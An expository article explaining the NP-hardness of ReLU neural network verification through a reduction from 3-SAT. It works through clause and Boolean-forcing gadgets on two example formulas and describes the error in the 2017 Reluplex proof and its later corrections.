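# Why neural network verification is NP-hard: encoding 3-SAT formulas as networks

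## The verification question and the 3-SAT problem

Neural network verification aims to prove statements about everything a neural network can output, whereas testing only samples its behaviour. A typical statement is a safety property, which holds when no input in a given range produces an output in a given forbidden set. Checking such a property is NP-hard for feed-forward networks with ReLU nodes, a very common kind. Roughly, this means a fast method that always gave the right answer could also be used to quickly solve a large family of other problems for which nobody has found a fast method. The proof translates logical formulas of a simple form, called 3-SAT formulas, into networks. Each network can reach a forbidden output exactly when some choice of true and false for the formula's variables makes the formula true.

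### ReLU networks

A feed-forward network computes a function in layers. The first layer holds the input numbers. Each node in a later layer multiplies the previous layer's numbers by fixed weights, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function to the total. The activation here is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps a positive total and replaces a negative one with zero. For example, if a node has weights 2 and −3 and bias 1, its total on the inputs 4 and 2 is 8 − 6 + 1 = 3, so it outputs 3. On the inputs 1 and 2 its total is 2 − 6 + 1 = −3, so it outputs 0. Some nodes, most often those in the last layer, output the total without applying ReLU.

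A few such nodes can already do something recognisable. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, a set of lecture notes, gives a network with three hidden nodes that computes the larger of two numbers:

max(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2) − ReLU(−x2)

The last two terms always add up to x2, and the first term adds the difference when x1 is larger. On the inputs 3 and 5, the three nodes output 0, 5 and 0, and the network outputs 5.

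Bollig then keeps the wiring but changes the weights to values such as 0.33 and 1.13, which are closer to what training might produce. The new network outputs 3.049 on (3, 2), 9.026 on (4, 9) and 92.79 on (4, 93), so it seems to compute the maximum with a small error. In all three trials the error is below 0.25, but this bound does not hold for all inputs between 0 and 100, since the network outputs 99.31 on (100, 100). One can find such a counterexample by hand in a network with three hidden nodes, but not in one with a few hundred, and further successful trials prove nothing about untested inputs.

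The weights and biases are restricted to rational numbers because complexity theory measures running time against the length of the written input. The length of a fraction is the number of binary digits in its numerator and denominator. The size of a network is the total length of its weights and biases.

### The violation query

A violation query consists of a network N, linear constraints on its inputs, and linear constraints that describe the forbidden outputs. A linear constraint bounds a weighted sum, as in 2x1 − x3 ≤ 5. A violation is a real-valued input x that meets all the input constraints and whose output N(x) meets all the output constraints. The problem is to decide whether a violation exists. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) calls this problem REACH, short for reachability, because a violation is an input from which the network reaches the set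 of forbidden outputs.

Suppose the safety property is "no input in this box gives an output above t". The box becomes a pair of bounds, li ≤ xi ≤ ui, for each input. The output side has to describe what must not happen, so the constraint is y > t and not y ≤ t. (Sälzer and Lange allow only ≤ and ≥ in their constraints. In that form the query has to say y ≥ t, and an output of exactly t counts as forbidden.)

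In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) checked networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network scores every possible piece of advice, and the system gives the one with the lowest score. One property concerns a distant, slow intruder. If the other aircraft is at least 55,947.691 feet away and flies at no more than 60 feet per second, while the drone flies at 1,145 feet per second or more, then the score for "clear of conflict" must be at most 1500. The violation query keeps these three conditions and adds the constraint that the score exceeds 1500.

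A property about which advice gets the lowest score may need more than one query. Another ACAS Xu property requires that "clear of conflict" never have the lowest score when an intruder is dead ahead and closing. An output is forbidden if that score is at most each of the four rival scores. These four constraints are joined by "and", so one query is enough. If the property instead requires "strong right" to have the lowest score, an output is forbidden if any of the four rivals scores lower. These constraints are joined by "or", which a single query cannot express, so it takes four, one for each rival. The property holds if the answer to all four is no.

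Finding a violation and certifying safety both answer the question of whether any input in the region produces a forbidden output. A single input is enough to prove a violation, since anyone can run the network on it and check the result. Proving safety requires covering every input in the region, and there are usually infinitely many. For this reason, Katz and colleagues considered the 1.5 million simulated encounters in earlier certification work on the aircraft system insufficient. A program that always reports correctly whether a violation exists can do both jobs, because a "no" certifies safety.

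### 3-SAT and two formulas

The translation starts from 3-SAT, a problem in logic. A Boolean variable takes the value 1 (true) or 0 (false). A literal is a variable or its negation, such as x2 or ¬x2, and ¬x2 is true when x2 is 0. A clause joins three literals by "or" (written ∨) and is false only when all three are false. A 3-SAT formula joins clauses by "and" (written ∧). The formula is satisfiable if some assignment of values to the variables makes every clause true, and the 3-SAT problem is to decide whether a given formula is satisfiable. We write n for the number of variables and m for the number of clauses.

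Two formulas will serve as test cases. Formula A, which both Bollig and Sälzer and Lange use as their example, has four variables and three clauses:

(x1 ∨ x2 ∨ x3) ∧ (¬x1 ∨ x2 ∨ ¬x3) ∧ (¬x2 ∨ x3 ∨ x4)

The formula is satisfiable. If x1 = 0, x2 = 1 and x3 = 1, the first clause is true because of x2, the second because of ¬x1, and the third because of x3, so x4 can take either value. In all, 10 of the 16 assignments satisfy the formula. The all-zero assignment does not, because it makes the first clause false.

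Formula B has only three variables but eight clauses, one for every way of placing negation signs on x1, x2 and x3:

(x1 ∨ x2 ∨ x3) ∧ (x1 ∨ x2 ∨ ¬x3) ∧ (x1 ∨ ¬x2 ∨ x3) ∧ (x1 ∨ ¬x2 ∨ ¬x3) ∧ (¬x1 ∨ x2 ∨ x3) ∧ (¬x1 ∨ x2 ∨ ¬x3) ∧ (¬x1 ∨ ¬x2 ∨ x3) ∧ (¬x1 ∨ ¬x2 ∨ ¬x3)

Each clause is false under exactly one assignment, the one that makes all three of its literals false. For (¬x1 ∨ x2 ∨ ¬x3), that is x1 = 1, x2 = 0, x3 = 1. The eight clauses of formula B rule out eight different assignments, which are all the assignments three variables allow. So every assignment falsifies exactly one clause and satisfies the other seven, and formula B is unsatisfiable. Deleting any one clause would make it satisfiable.

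Checking every assignment is easy with three or four variables, but a formula with n variables has 2^n assignments, which is about 10^30 when n is 100.

### P, NP and coNP

Complexity theory classifies yes-or-no problems by how the time needed to solve them grows with the length of the input. P is the class of problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length, such as its square or cube. NP is the class of problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a program can check in polynomial time. MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021) gives jigsaw puzzles and Sudoku as everyday examples of problems that may be hard to solve but whose solutions can be confirmed at a glance. 3-SAT is in NP because a satisfying assignment is such a proof. It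 takes one bit per variable, and a program can check it in a single pass through the clauses.

Membership in NP does not make a problem hard. Every problem in P is also in NP, and a problem known to be in NP may later turn out to be in P. For example, researchers knew by the mid-1970s that testing whether a number is prime is in NP, but they did not find a polynomial-time algorithm for it until 2002.

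The class coNP instead contains questions whose "no" answers have short proofs. "Is this formula unsatisfiable?" is a coNP question, because one satisfying assignment proves the answer is "no". A table of eight rows proves that formula B is unsatisfiable, but such a table doubles in length with every added variable, and no known kind of proof stays short for all unsatisfiable formulas. "Is this network safe?" is also a coNP question, because one violation proves the answer is "no". Bollig places the "for all" version of ReLU verification among the hardest problems in coNP.

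"Hardest" is defined precisely in terms of reductions. A polynomial-time reduction from problem K to problem L is an algorithm that rewrites any instance of K, in polynomial time, as an instance of L with the same answer. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. 3-SAT is NP-complete. Running one reduction after another gives another reduction, so a single reduction from 3-SAT to the violation query is enough to show that the violation query is NP-hard.

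NP-hardness therefore rules out a polynomial-time algorithm provided that P and NP are different classes, which most specialists believe but nobody has proved. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* reports a machine-checked proof about an algebraic analogue of the question, but states that P versus NP itself remains open. NP-hardness also does not imply that 3-SAT takes exponential time. That is a stronger conjecture, the exponential time hypothesis, which may be in some doubt. *Another AI Breakthrough*, a blog post by twyman, a self-described non-expert, relays a claim, still under review, that an AI found a 3-SAT algorithm that would refute it. This is weak evidence, but even if the claim is correct, the reduction from 3-SAT to networks would still hold, because it relates the difficulty of the two problems without specifying how long either takes.

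### What a reduction has to deliver

To show that verification is hard, one takes an arbitrary 3-SAT formula and builds a network from it. Anyone with a fast verifier could then decide 3-SAT quickly by building the network, running the verifier and reading off the answer. Many verification tools depend on the opposite translation, from networks into logical formulas, but that translation shows only that verification is no harder than deciding formulas in that logic. Bollig's notes use a translation of networks into linear arithmetic for the upper bound on difficulty and the construction from 3-SAT for the lower bound.

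A proof by reduction from 3-SAT owes three things:

1. A construction that turns every formula into a network and its constraints in polynomial time.
2. Satisfiable implies violation: if some assignment makes the formula true, some allowed input gives a forbidden output.
3. Violation implies satisfiable: if some allowed input gives a forbidden output, some assignment makes the formula true.

The first requirement rules out a network with one node for each of the 2^n assignments, which would be too big to write down in time. It also rules out solving the formula first and then drawing a suitable network, because the hard work would already be done. Without the second requirement, a verifier could declare the network for formula A safe, and formula A would wrongly pass for unsatisfiable. Without the third, the network for formula B could have a violation that corresponds to no assignment. This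 last problem is the most serious, because variables in a formula can only be 0 or 1, while a network also accepts inputs such as 0.5. The hardness half of the original 2017 proof fails for this reason.

Proofs often call the second requirement completeness and the third soundness. (The word "complete" in "NP-complete" is unrelated.) The requirements stay the same even when the network is very different. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) encodes a whole assignment in the base-4 digits of one input number, with digit 1 for true and digit 3 for false, and uses an output of 0 to signal success. Its hardness proof still consists of a completeness claim, a soundness claim and the remark that the map from formulas to networks can be computed in polynomial time.

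### Where the theorem comes from

The theorem first appeared in an appendix to *Reluplex*, which Katz and his four co-authors, all at Stanford, wrote to present an algorithm that extends the standard simplex method for linear constraints to handle ReLU nodes. They tested it on ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The system's advice came from a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about fitting it into certified aircraft hardware. An array of 45 neural networks could replace the table in under 3 megabytes. Each network takes five inputs (the distance to the intruder, two angles and two speeds), passes them through six hidden layers with 300 ReLU nodes in all, and scores five pieces of advice: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Before anyone could trust the networks in flight, someone had to show that no combination of inputs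 produces a dangerous recommendation.

In that setting, the hardness result played a supporting role. It meant that the algorithm could be expected to perform poorly in the worst case, though the paper immediately added that solvers for problems of this kind often do much better in practice. Later work has given the appendix more prominence than the paper did. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) credits Katz and colleagues with settling the complexity of reachability for ReLU networks, and *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) calls the link to 3-SAT a classic result. Sälzer and Lange checked the argument line by line and found flaws in the proofs of both hardness and membership in NP, but saw no reason to doubt the claim itself.

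## Building the network from a formula: negation, clause, conjunction and output

The part of the hardness proof that evaluates the formula works as long as every input is exactly 0 or 1. Katz and colleagues start from this assumption for simplicity and deal with other inputs afterwards. Sälzer and Lange do the same, so their reductions establish NP-hardness for both kinds of input, as *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) points out. Ruling out fractional inputs requires an extra gadget, but the rest of the network stays the same.

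The network has one input for each variable, which is 1 if the variable is true and 0 if it is false. Negation gadgets compute the negated literals, a clause gadget for each clause combines its three literals, and a conjunction gadget then combines the clauses.

### The negation and clause gadgets

The negation gadget computes 1 − x with a single node of weight −1 and bias 1, and it needs no ReLU. After this step, every literal in every clause has a value q, which is 1 if the literal is true and 0 if it is false.

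A clause is true if at least one of its values q1, q2 and q3 is 1, so the sum q1 + q2 + q3 is 0 exactly when the clause is false. Adding these sums across clauses does not show whether the whole formula is true, because a clause with two or three true literals can make up for a clause with none. In formula A, (x1 ∨ x2 ∨ x3) ∧ (¬x1 ∨ x2 ∨ ¬x3) ∧ (¬x2 ∨ x3 ∨ x4), setting all four variables to 0 gives the three clauses 0, 2 and 1 true literals. The total is 3, yet the first clause is false. The input (1, 0, 0, 0) satisfies the formula with one true literal in each clause, and its total is also 3. No output constraint on the total can therefore accept the satisfying assignment and reject the falsifying one.

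Rescaling the sum does not help. A linear function that gives 0 for no true literals and 1 for one true literal has to give 3 for three. The function needs a bend after 1, and the ReLU supplies it:

clause output = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q1 + q2 + q3))

| True literals | 1 − sum | max(0, 1 − sum) | Clause output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | −2 | 0 | 1 |

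The inner ReLU node outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true, and subtracting this output from 1 reverses the two values. When two or three literals are true, the total inside the ReLU is negative, so the ReLU outputs 0 and the clause output stays at 1. The formula therefore equals min(1, q1 + q2 + q3). Katz and colleagues single out this cap at 1 as the key part of the gadget.

Other gadgets can also compute a clause. On values of 0 and 1, "or" is the same as the maximum, so one option is to feed one copy of the three-node network for max(x1, x2) into another. This takes six ReLU nodes, where the clause gadget needs one. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, take the difference max(0, s) − max(0, s − 1), where s is the sum of the literals, and apply one more ReLU to the result. For s = 0, 1, 2 and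 3, the difference is 0, 1, 1 and 1. This version needs more nodes per clause than the original gadget, but all of them are ReLU nodes, whereas the original does its final subtraction in a node without a ReLU.

### The conjunction gadget and the output constraint

The conjunction gadget is a node that adds up the clause outputs:

y = (output of clause 1) + … + (output of clause m)

Each clause output is 0 or 1, so y is the number of true clauses, and the formula is true exactly when y = m. The output constraint of the violation query, not the gadget, tests for this. Katz and colleagues write the constraint as requiring y to lie in the range from m to m. For formula A the constraint is y = 3, and for formula B, the unsatisfiable formula with eight clauses, y = 8.

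The equation y = m is equivalent to two linear constraints, y ≥ m and y ≤ m. On Boolean inputs, the second always holds because y is the sum of m clause outputs, each at most 1. The query could therefore use y ≥ m alone. It could even use y ≥ m − ½, because y is a whole number on these inputs, so any value of at least m − ½ is also at least m.

The clause gadget needs a cap only because the network combines all clauses into one number before the constraint applies. A network with one output per clause could output the plain sums of literals, with a separate constraint requiring each sum to be at least 1. Sälzer and Lange use this arrangement in one of their variants. It simplifies the network but requires more constraints. A reduction with a single output and a single threshold gives a stronger result, since it shows that even very simple safety properties are hard to check.

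The test for "all clauses true" can also go inside the network, as one more ReLU node:

max(0, y − (m − 1))

If all m clauses are true, this node outputs m − (m − 1) = 1. If at least one clause is false, y is at most m − 1, so y − (m − 1) is zero or negative and the node outputs 0. For formula A, the node computes max(0, y − 2), which turns a sum of 3 into 1 and any smaller sum into 0. Alsmann and colleagues build their network this way and require an output of exactly 1.

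With this extra node, the safety property is that the output never reaches 1, whatever the formula, whereas with the plain sum the threshold depends on the number of clauses. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* relies on the in-network test because the output is then never negative, and the formula is unsatisfiable exactly when the network always outputs zero.

The extra node discards information, though. The plain sum is the number of clauses an assignment satisfies, so its maximum over all Boolean inputs solves MaxSAT, the harder problem of finding the largest number of clauses that any one assignment can satisfy. For formula B the plain sum is 7 on every Boolean input. The in-network test outputs 0 for formula B, as it would for a formula in which no assignment satisfied more than half the clauses.

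The networks in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* output y − (m − 1) without a final ReLU. This value is 1 if every clause is true and 0 or less otherwise. A final ReLU would only change negative values to 0, which is unnecessary because the output constraint requires the value to be 1.

### Lining up the layers

Each layer of a feed-forward network receives only the outputs of the layer before it. This causes a small problem in the second clause of formula A, ¬x1 ∨ x2 ∨ ¬x3. The clause gadget needs 1 − x1, x2 and 1 − x3 together, but the two negations occupy a layer of their own, and x2 cannot skip that layer. Sälzer and Lange solve this with identity nodes, which have a single weight of 1, a bias of 0 and no ReLU, and so pass their input on unchanged. With or, not and and₃ as names for the gadgets, their network for formula A computes

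and₃( or(x1, x2, x3), or(not(x1), x2, not(x3)), or(not(x2), x3, x4) )

If every occurrence of a literal gets its own node, the first hidden layer contains three negation nodes and six identity nodes. The second contains three ReLU nodes, one for each clause. The third contains three nodes that each subtract one of these results from 1, and the output node adds up the three clause values.

This network mixes ReLU nodes with nodes that have no ReLU. Sälzer and Lange anticipate the objection that it is not a typical feed-forward network, since designers commonly use the same activation function throughout. They answer it by replacing each identity node in a hidden layer with two ReLU nodes. (They use "identity node" for any node without a ReLU, including those that compute 1 − x.) The replacement rests on the equation

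z = max(0, z) − max(0, −z)

If z is 5, the right-hand side is 5 − 0. If z is −2, it is 0 − 2. At most one of the two terms is above zero. That term equals the absolute value of z, and the sign in front of it makes the result equal z. A small example network in the Reluplex paper works the same way. It has one input, two hidden ReLU nodes and one output, and the output always equals the input.

Suppose a node without a ReLU computes z = c1·x1 + … + ck·xk + b and passes z on with weight w. Two ReLU nodes can replace it. The first has the same incoming weights, bias and outgoing weight, and the second has all of these negated. The next layer then receives w·max(0, z) − w·max(0, −z), which is w·z, as before. If z goes to several nodes, the same change applies to each outgoing weight.

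The replacement works for every real z. On Boolean inputs, the values in this network are never negative before or after the clause nodes, so the second node of each pair always outputs 0 and one ReLU node would be enough. Alsmann and colleagues therefore use only max(0, x) for a plain literal and max(0, 1 − x) for a negated one.

No later layer can recombine a pair at the output node, but y is never negative on Boolean inputs, so applying a ReLU directly to the output leaves it unchanged. With these changes, every node in the network has a ReLU, so the problem is also NP-hard for pure ReLU networks.

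### Folding the negations into the weights

Separate gadgets make the construction easy to follow, but most of their nodes are unnecessary. Two linear steps in a row, with no ReLU between them, always combine into one linear step. A negation is linear and feeds into the weighted sum of a clause node, so the clause node can do the negation itself. For the second clause of formula A, the total inside the ReLU is

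1 − ((1 − x1) + x2 + (1 − x3)) = x1 − x2 + x3 − 1

The clause therefore needs a single hidden node, h2 = max(0, x1 − x2 + x3 − 1), in which x4 has weight 0. The node outputs 1 when x1 = 1, x2 = 0 and x3 = 1, the only combination that makes the clause false, and 0 on every other Boolean input.

*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* states the general rule. A variable gets weight −1 if it appears plainly in the clause, +1 if it appears negated, and 0 if it does not appear. The bias is 1 minus the number of negated literals. The signs look reversed because the node detects a false clause, and a true plain literal makes the clause true. If a variable appears more than once in the same clause, its weights add up. The clause x1 ∨ ¬x1 ∨ x2, which is always true, gets weight 0 on x1, weight −1 on x2 and bias 0, so its node always outputs 0.

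The subtraction from 1 at the end of each clause gadget is linear as well, and the output node can absorb it. If hj is the hidden node for clause j, then

y = (1 − h1) + … + (1 − hm) = m − h1 − … − hm

The number of true clauses is m minus the number of false ones. Only the ReLU in each clause gadget still needs its own node, so the whole formula fits into one hidden layer.

### Formula A as a network

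The rule gives these hidden nodes for formula A:

| Node | Clause | Weight on x1 | Weight on x2 | Weight on x3 | Weight on x4 | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | x1 ∨ x2 ∨ x3 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| h2 | ¬x1 ∨ x2 ∨ ¬x3 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| h3 | ¬x2 ∨ x3 ∨ x4 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The output node has bias 3 and weight −1 on each of h1, h2 and h3, so y = 3 − h1 − h2 − h3. The forbidden output is y = 3.

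For the input (0, 1, 0, 1), where x2 and x4 are true, the total is −1 + 1 = 0 at h1, −1 − 1 = −2 at h2 and 1 − 1 = 0 at h3. The ReLU outputs 0 for all three, so the clause outputs 1 − h1, 1 − h2 and 1 − h3 are all 1. The network outputs 3, which is a violation.

If x4 changes to 0, the first two nodes still output 0 because they do not depend on x4. The total at h3 rises from 0 to 1, because the weight of −1 on x4 no longer cancels the weight of 1 on x2. The clause outputs are then 1, 1 and 0, and the network outputs 2. In the formula, x4 was the only true literal in the third clause, so setting it to false makes that clause false.

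The next table adds two more inputs, so that each clause fails once.

| Input (x1, x2, x3, x4) | Totals before the ReLU | h1, h2, h3 | Clause outputs | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0, −2, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 |
| (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0, −2, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 2 |
| (0, 0, 0, 0) | 1, −1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1 | 2 |
| (1, 0, 1, 0) | −1, 1, −1 | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1 | 2 |

The all-zero input now gives 2, whereas the plain sum of literals gave it the same value as a satisfying assignment. Of the 16 Boolean inputs, the network outputs 3 on the ten that satisfy the formula and 2 on the other six. It never outputs less than 2 because no assignment makes two clauses of formula A false at once.

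Formula B gives a network with three inputs and eight hidden nodes. Every Boolean input switches on exactly one hidden node, the one whose clause it makes false, so the output is 8 − 1 = 7. The constraint y = 8 therefore never holds on Boolean inputs, so the network is safe on them.

### How large the network gets

A reduction has to run in polynomial time, so the size of the network must be at most polynomial in the length of the formula. The table lists the number of hidden nodes and nonzero weights in each version for m clauses, assuming that every occurrence of a literal gets its own node in the first two versions and that no variable appears twice in a clause.

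| Version | Hidden nodes | Nonzero weights | Formula A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate gadgets with identity nodes | 5m | 8m | 15 nodes, 24 weights |
| The same, with two ReLU nodes for each identity node | 9m | 16m | 27 nodes, 48 weights |
| Negations and subtractions folded in | m | 4m | 3 nodes, 12 weights |

All three versions grow in proportion to the number of clauses. In the folded version, each clause adds one hidden node with three incoming weights and one outgoing weight. Each weight is 1 or −1, and the clause node's bias is 1, 0, −1 or −2. The only number that grows with the formula is the output node's bias, m, which can be written in about log₂ m binary digits. A program can produce the network in a single pass through the formula, turning each clause into one row of weights.

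The first layer, written as a full matrix, has n × m entries, most of them zero. A formula with 100 variables and 500 clauses gives 50,000 entries, of which at most 1,500 are nonzero. The full matrix grows faster than the formula, but only polynomially, so the reduction remains valid.

These are also realistic sizes for test problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), the report on a contest between verification programs, describes a benchmark that applies this construction to random formulas with up to 100 variables and up to five clauses per variable. Each network has one hidden node per clause and two per variable to exclude fractional inputs, so the largest have about 700 hidden nodes.

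Larger formulas make the network wider but do not add layers. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* notes that reductions that use one node per variable therefore do not apply to networks whose layers all have a small fixed width.

### Why the construction is correct

The proof needs the fact that, on a Boolean input, y equals the number of clauses that the corresponding assignment makes true. If every xi is 0 or 1, then so is every 1 − xi, so each literal has the value 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. The sum of the three literals in a clause is then 0, 1, 2 or 3. The clause gadget maps 0 to 0 and the other three sums to 1, so its output is 1 exactly when the clause is true. Since y is the sum of these outputs, it equals the number of true clauses. Folding the negations into the weights does not affect the argument, because the folded network computes the same function.

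**A satisfiable formula implies a violation.** If an assignment makes the formula true, it makes all m clauses true. Given the assignment's values as input, the network therefore outputs y = m, so that input is a violation.

**A violation implies that the formula is satisfiable.** Suppose some Boolean input gives y = m. Since y is the sum of m clause outputs, each 0 or 1, it can equal m only if every clause output is 1. Every clause is then true, so the input satisfies the formula.

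Both directions assume that the input is Boolean. In the first, this always holds because an assignment consists of zeros and ones. In the second, the input comes from the verifier, which could return fractional values without the assumption. The hardness proof is already complete for networks whose inputs are all yes-or-no features, provided the verifier checks only Boolean inputs.

### Reading the assignment off a violation

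A violation of the safety property is a satisfying assignment, which is usually what someone solving a formula hopes to find. This is because the reduction chooses a property that holds exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. For formula A, the property is "no Boolean input gives an output of 3". Since the output counts true clauses, an input violates this property only if it makes all the clauses true.

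If a verifier returns the input (0, 1, 0, 1), the input directly gives the assignment x1 false, x2 true, x3 false and x4 true. This assignment satisfies the original formula because x2 makes the first two clauses true and x4 makes the third true, which anyone can check without looking at the network. Different assignments correspond to different Boolean inputs, so formula A's ten satisfying assignments give exactly ten Boolean violations.

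Verification programs often give their answers in terms from logic. Reluplex, the algorithm of Katz and colleagues, returns SAT if it finds an input that meets all the constraints and UNSAT if none exists. For a collision-avoidance network, SAT means that the network can give advice the property forbids. For a network built from a formula, with inputs restricted to Boolean values, SAT means that the formula is satisfiable, and UNSAT proves that no assignment satisfies it.

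## Excluding inputs between 0 and 1

The network built from a formula gives the right answer on Boolean inputs, but a violation query searches all real-valued inputs, and a fractional input can make a clause gadget output 1 without making any literal true. Formula B, which contains all eight sign patterns on three variables, is unsatisfiable. On the input (½, ½, ½), every literal has the value ½, because 1 − ½ is also ½. Each clause sum is therefore 1.5, the clause gadget caps it at 1, and the total is y = 8. Because 8 is the forbidden output, a verifier would report a violation, and formula B would be wrongly classified as satisfiable.

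When every input is ½, each literal is also ½, negated or not. Each clause has three literals, so every clause gadget outputs 1 and the total is m, whatever the formula. Unless something excludes fractional inputs, the answer to every query is therefore "yes".

Excluding only the midpoint would leave other false violations. At any input to formula B's network, the smallest of the eight clause sums is found by taking the smaller of xi and 1 − xi for each variable and adding the three results. The network outputs 8 whenever this sum is at least 1, as it is at (0.4, 0.4, 0.4), where the sum is 1.2, and at (½, ½, 0), where it is exactly 1. Within the cube of inputs from 0 to 1, the false violations fill an octahedron whose corners are the centres of the cube's faces, which is one sixth of the cube's volume. Each false violation in the cube has at least two fractional coordinates, because a single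 one adds at most ½ to the smallest sum.

### Why input constraints are not enough

Linear constraints on the inputs cannot allow every assignment of 0s and 1s while excluding the values in between. If two input points satisfy a linear constraint such as 2x1 − x3 ≤ 5, then so does every point on the line segment between them, because its weighted sum lies between theirs. The same is true of several linear constraints joined by "and", so the set of allowed inputs is convex. Constraints that allow every assignment must allow (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1), so they also allow the midpoint (½, ½, ½).

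Sälzer and Lange give a slightly different reason, namely that conjunctions of inequalities describe only hyperrectangles, which are higher-dimensional boxes. This is true if each inequality involves a single variable. A constraint such as x1 + x2 ≤ 1 cuts a square down to a triangle, but a triangle is also convex, so their conclusion still holds.

Output constraints are also linear, but they apply to values that the network computes with ReLU nodes. These values can be piecewise linear functions of the input that are high at both ends of an interval and low in the middle. A Boolean-forcing gadget can exclude fractional inputs by placing a lower bound on such a function, so that the constraint holds only on two separate parts of the interval.

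### The 2017 gadget and its error

Katz and colleagues restrict every input to the range from 0 to 1 and choose a very small number ε > 0. For each variable, they add a gadget that computes

g(x) = max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε)

and they require its output to lie in [0, ε]. They claim that, for x in [0, 1], this holds if and only if x is in [0, ε] or in [1 − ε, 1], and they call the claim "straightforward to show". The table gives the gadget's output for ε = 0.05.

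| x | max(0, 0.05 − x) | max(0, x − 0.95) | g(x) | Within [0, 0.05]? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | yes |
| 0.02 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.03 | yes |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 0.98 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | yes |

The first term is positive only below ε, and the second only above 1 − ε. Between ε and 1 − ε the gadget outputs 0, which is in the permitted range. The gadget gives different outputs at the ends of the interval and in the middle, but the constraint accepts both. Sälzer and Lange (2021) pointed this out in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, using the counterexample x = 2ε. They added that for every ε up to ½ the output lies in [0, ε] for every input, so the constraint excludes no inputs.

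The error carries through to the whole query. Because Katz and colleagues intend to admit inputs slightly away from 0 and 1, they relax the condition on the total from y = m to the range from m(1 − ε) to m. They also require ε < 1/(m + 3), which for formula B is 1/11, or about 0.091, so ε = 0.05 is small enough. The input (½, ½, ½) then meets every constraint:

| Constraint for formula B | Value at (½, ½, ½) |
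|---|---|
| each input in [0, 1] | 0.5 |
| each Boolean-forcing gadget in [0, 0.05] | 0 |
| total in [7.6, 8] | 8 |

The relaxed total is not the cause, since on Boolean inputs the network for formula B outputs 7, which is correctly outside the range. The proof's rule for turning a violation into an assignment maps values up to ε to 0 and values from 1 − ε to 1. The rule does not cover ½, because the proof assumes that such a value never occurs.

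If an assignment satisfies the formula, the corresponding Boolean input makes every forcing gadget output ε and the total equal m, so a violation exists. But a violation also exists when the formula is unsatisfiable, so the reduction fails in that direction only.

### A gadget that is zero only at 0 and 1

Sälzer and Lange replace the gadget with

bool(x) = max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½

and require the output to be exactly 0. If x is below ½, the second term is 0 and the expression simplifies to −x, which is 0 only at x = 0. If x is ½ or more, the first term is 0 and the expression simplifies to x − 1, which is 0 only at x = 1. So bool(x) = 0 if and only if x is 0 or 1.

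The two max terms add up to the distance between x and ½, which is exactly ½ only when x is 0 or 1. Between 0 and 1 the output is negative, with a minimum of −½ at the midpoint. Outside that interval the output is positive (it is 1 at x = −1 and x = 2), so the equation bool(x) = 0 excludes those inputs too, and the query needs no input constraints. If the query does restrict the inputs to [0, 1], the output is never positive, and the inequality bool(x) ≥ 0 is enough.

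The gadget uses two ReLU nodes per variable. They read the input directly, so they can sit in the same hidden layer as the clause nodes. Formula A then needs 3 + 8 = 11 hidden nodes, and formula B needs 8 + 6 = 14. The benchmark networks in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* likewise have a second output that must equal 0 to show that the inputs are binary.

### The completed hardness proof

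This gadget completes the proof that the violation query is NP-hard. Given a 3-SAT formula with n variables and m clauses, the reduction builds the network from the previous section, with output y, and adds an output zi = bool(xi) for each variable. The query has no input constraints, and its output constraints are y = m and zi = 0 for every i.

1. **The construction takes polynomial time.** The part of the network that evaluates the formula already meets this requirement. The new gadgets add only 2n hidden nodes and n outputs, with weights of 1 or −1 and biases of ½ or −½.
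2. **A satisfiable formula implies a violation.** Use the values of a satisfying assignment as the input. Each value is 0 or 1, so every zi is 0. All m clauses are true, so y = m.
3. **A violation implies that the formula is satisfiable.** In a violation every zi is 0, so every xi is 0 or 1. The previous section showed that a Boolean input with y = m is a satisfying assignment.

For formula B, the equations zi = 0 leave only the eight corners of the cube, where y = 7, so the query has no violation. For formula A, they leave sixteen inputs, and the ten that satisfy the formula are violations.

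NP-completeness also requires membership in NP, and the 2017 argument for that has a separate gap.

### Keeping the original gadget

Katz and colleagues corrected their proof in a 2021 journal version by requiring the forcing gadget's output to lie in [ε/2, ε] instead of [0, ε]. Sälzer and Lange describe their gadget as an alternative to this correction.

Raising the lower limit on the output to ε/2 is enough to make the original gadget work. If ε is at most ½, the gadget's two terms are never positive at the same time. In the middle of the interval the output is 0, which is now too low. Near 0 the output is ε − x, which is at least ε/2 exactly when x ≤ ε/2. Near 1 the output is x − 1 + ε, which is at least ε/2 exactly when x ≥ 1 − ε/2. The allowed inputs are therefore those within ε/2 of 0 or 1.

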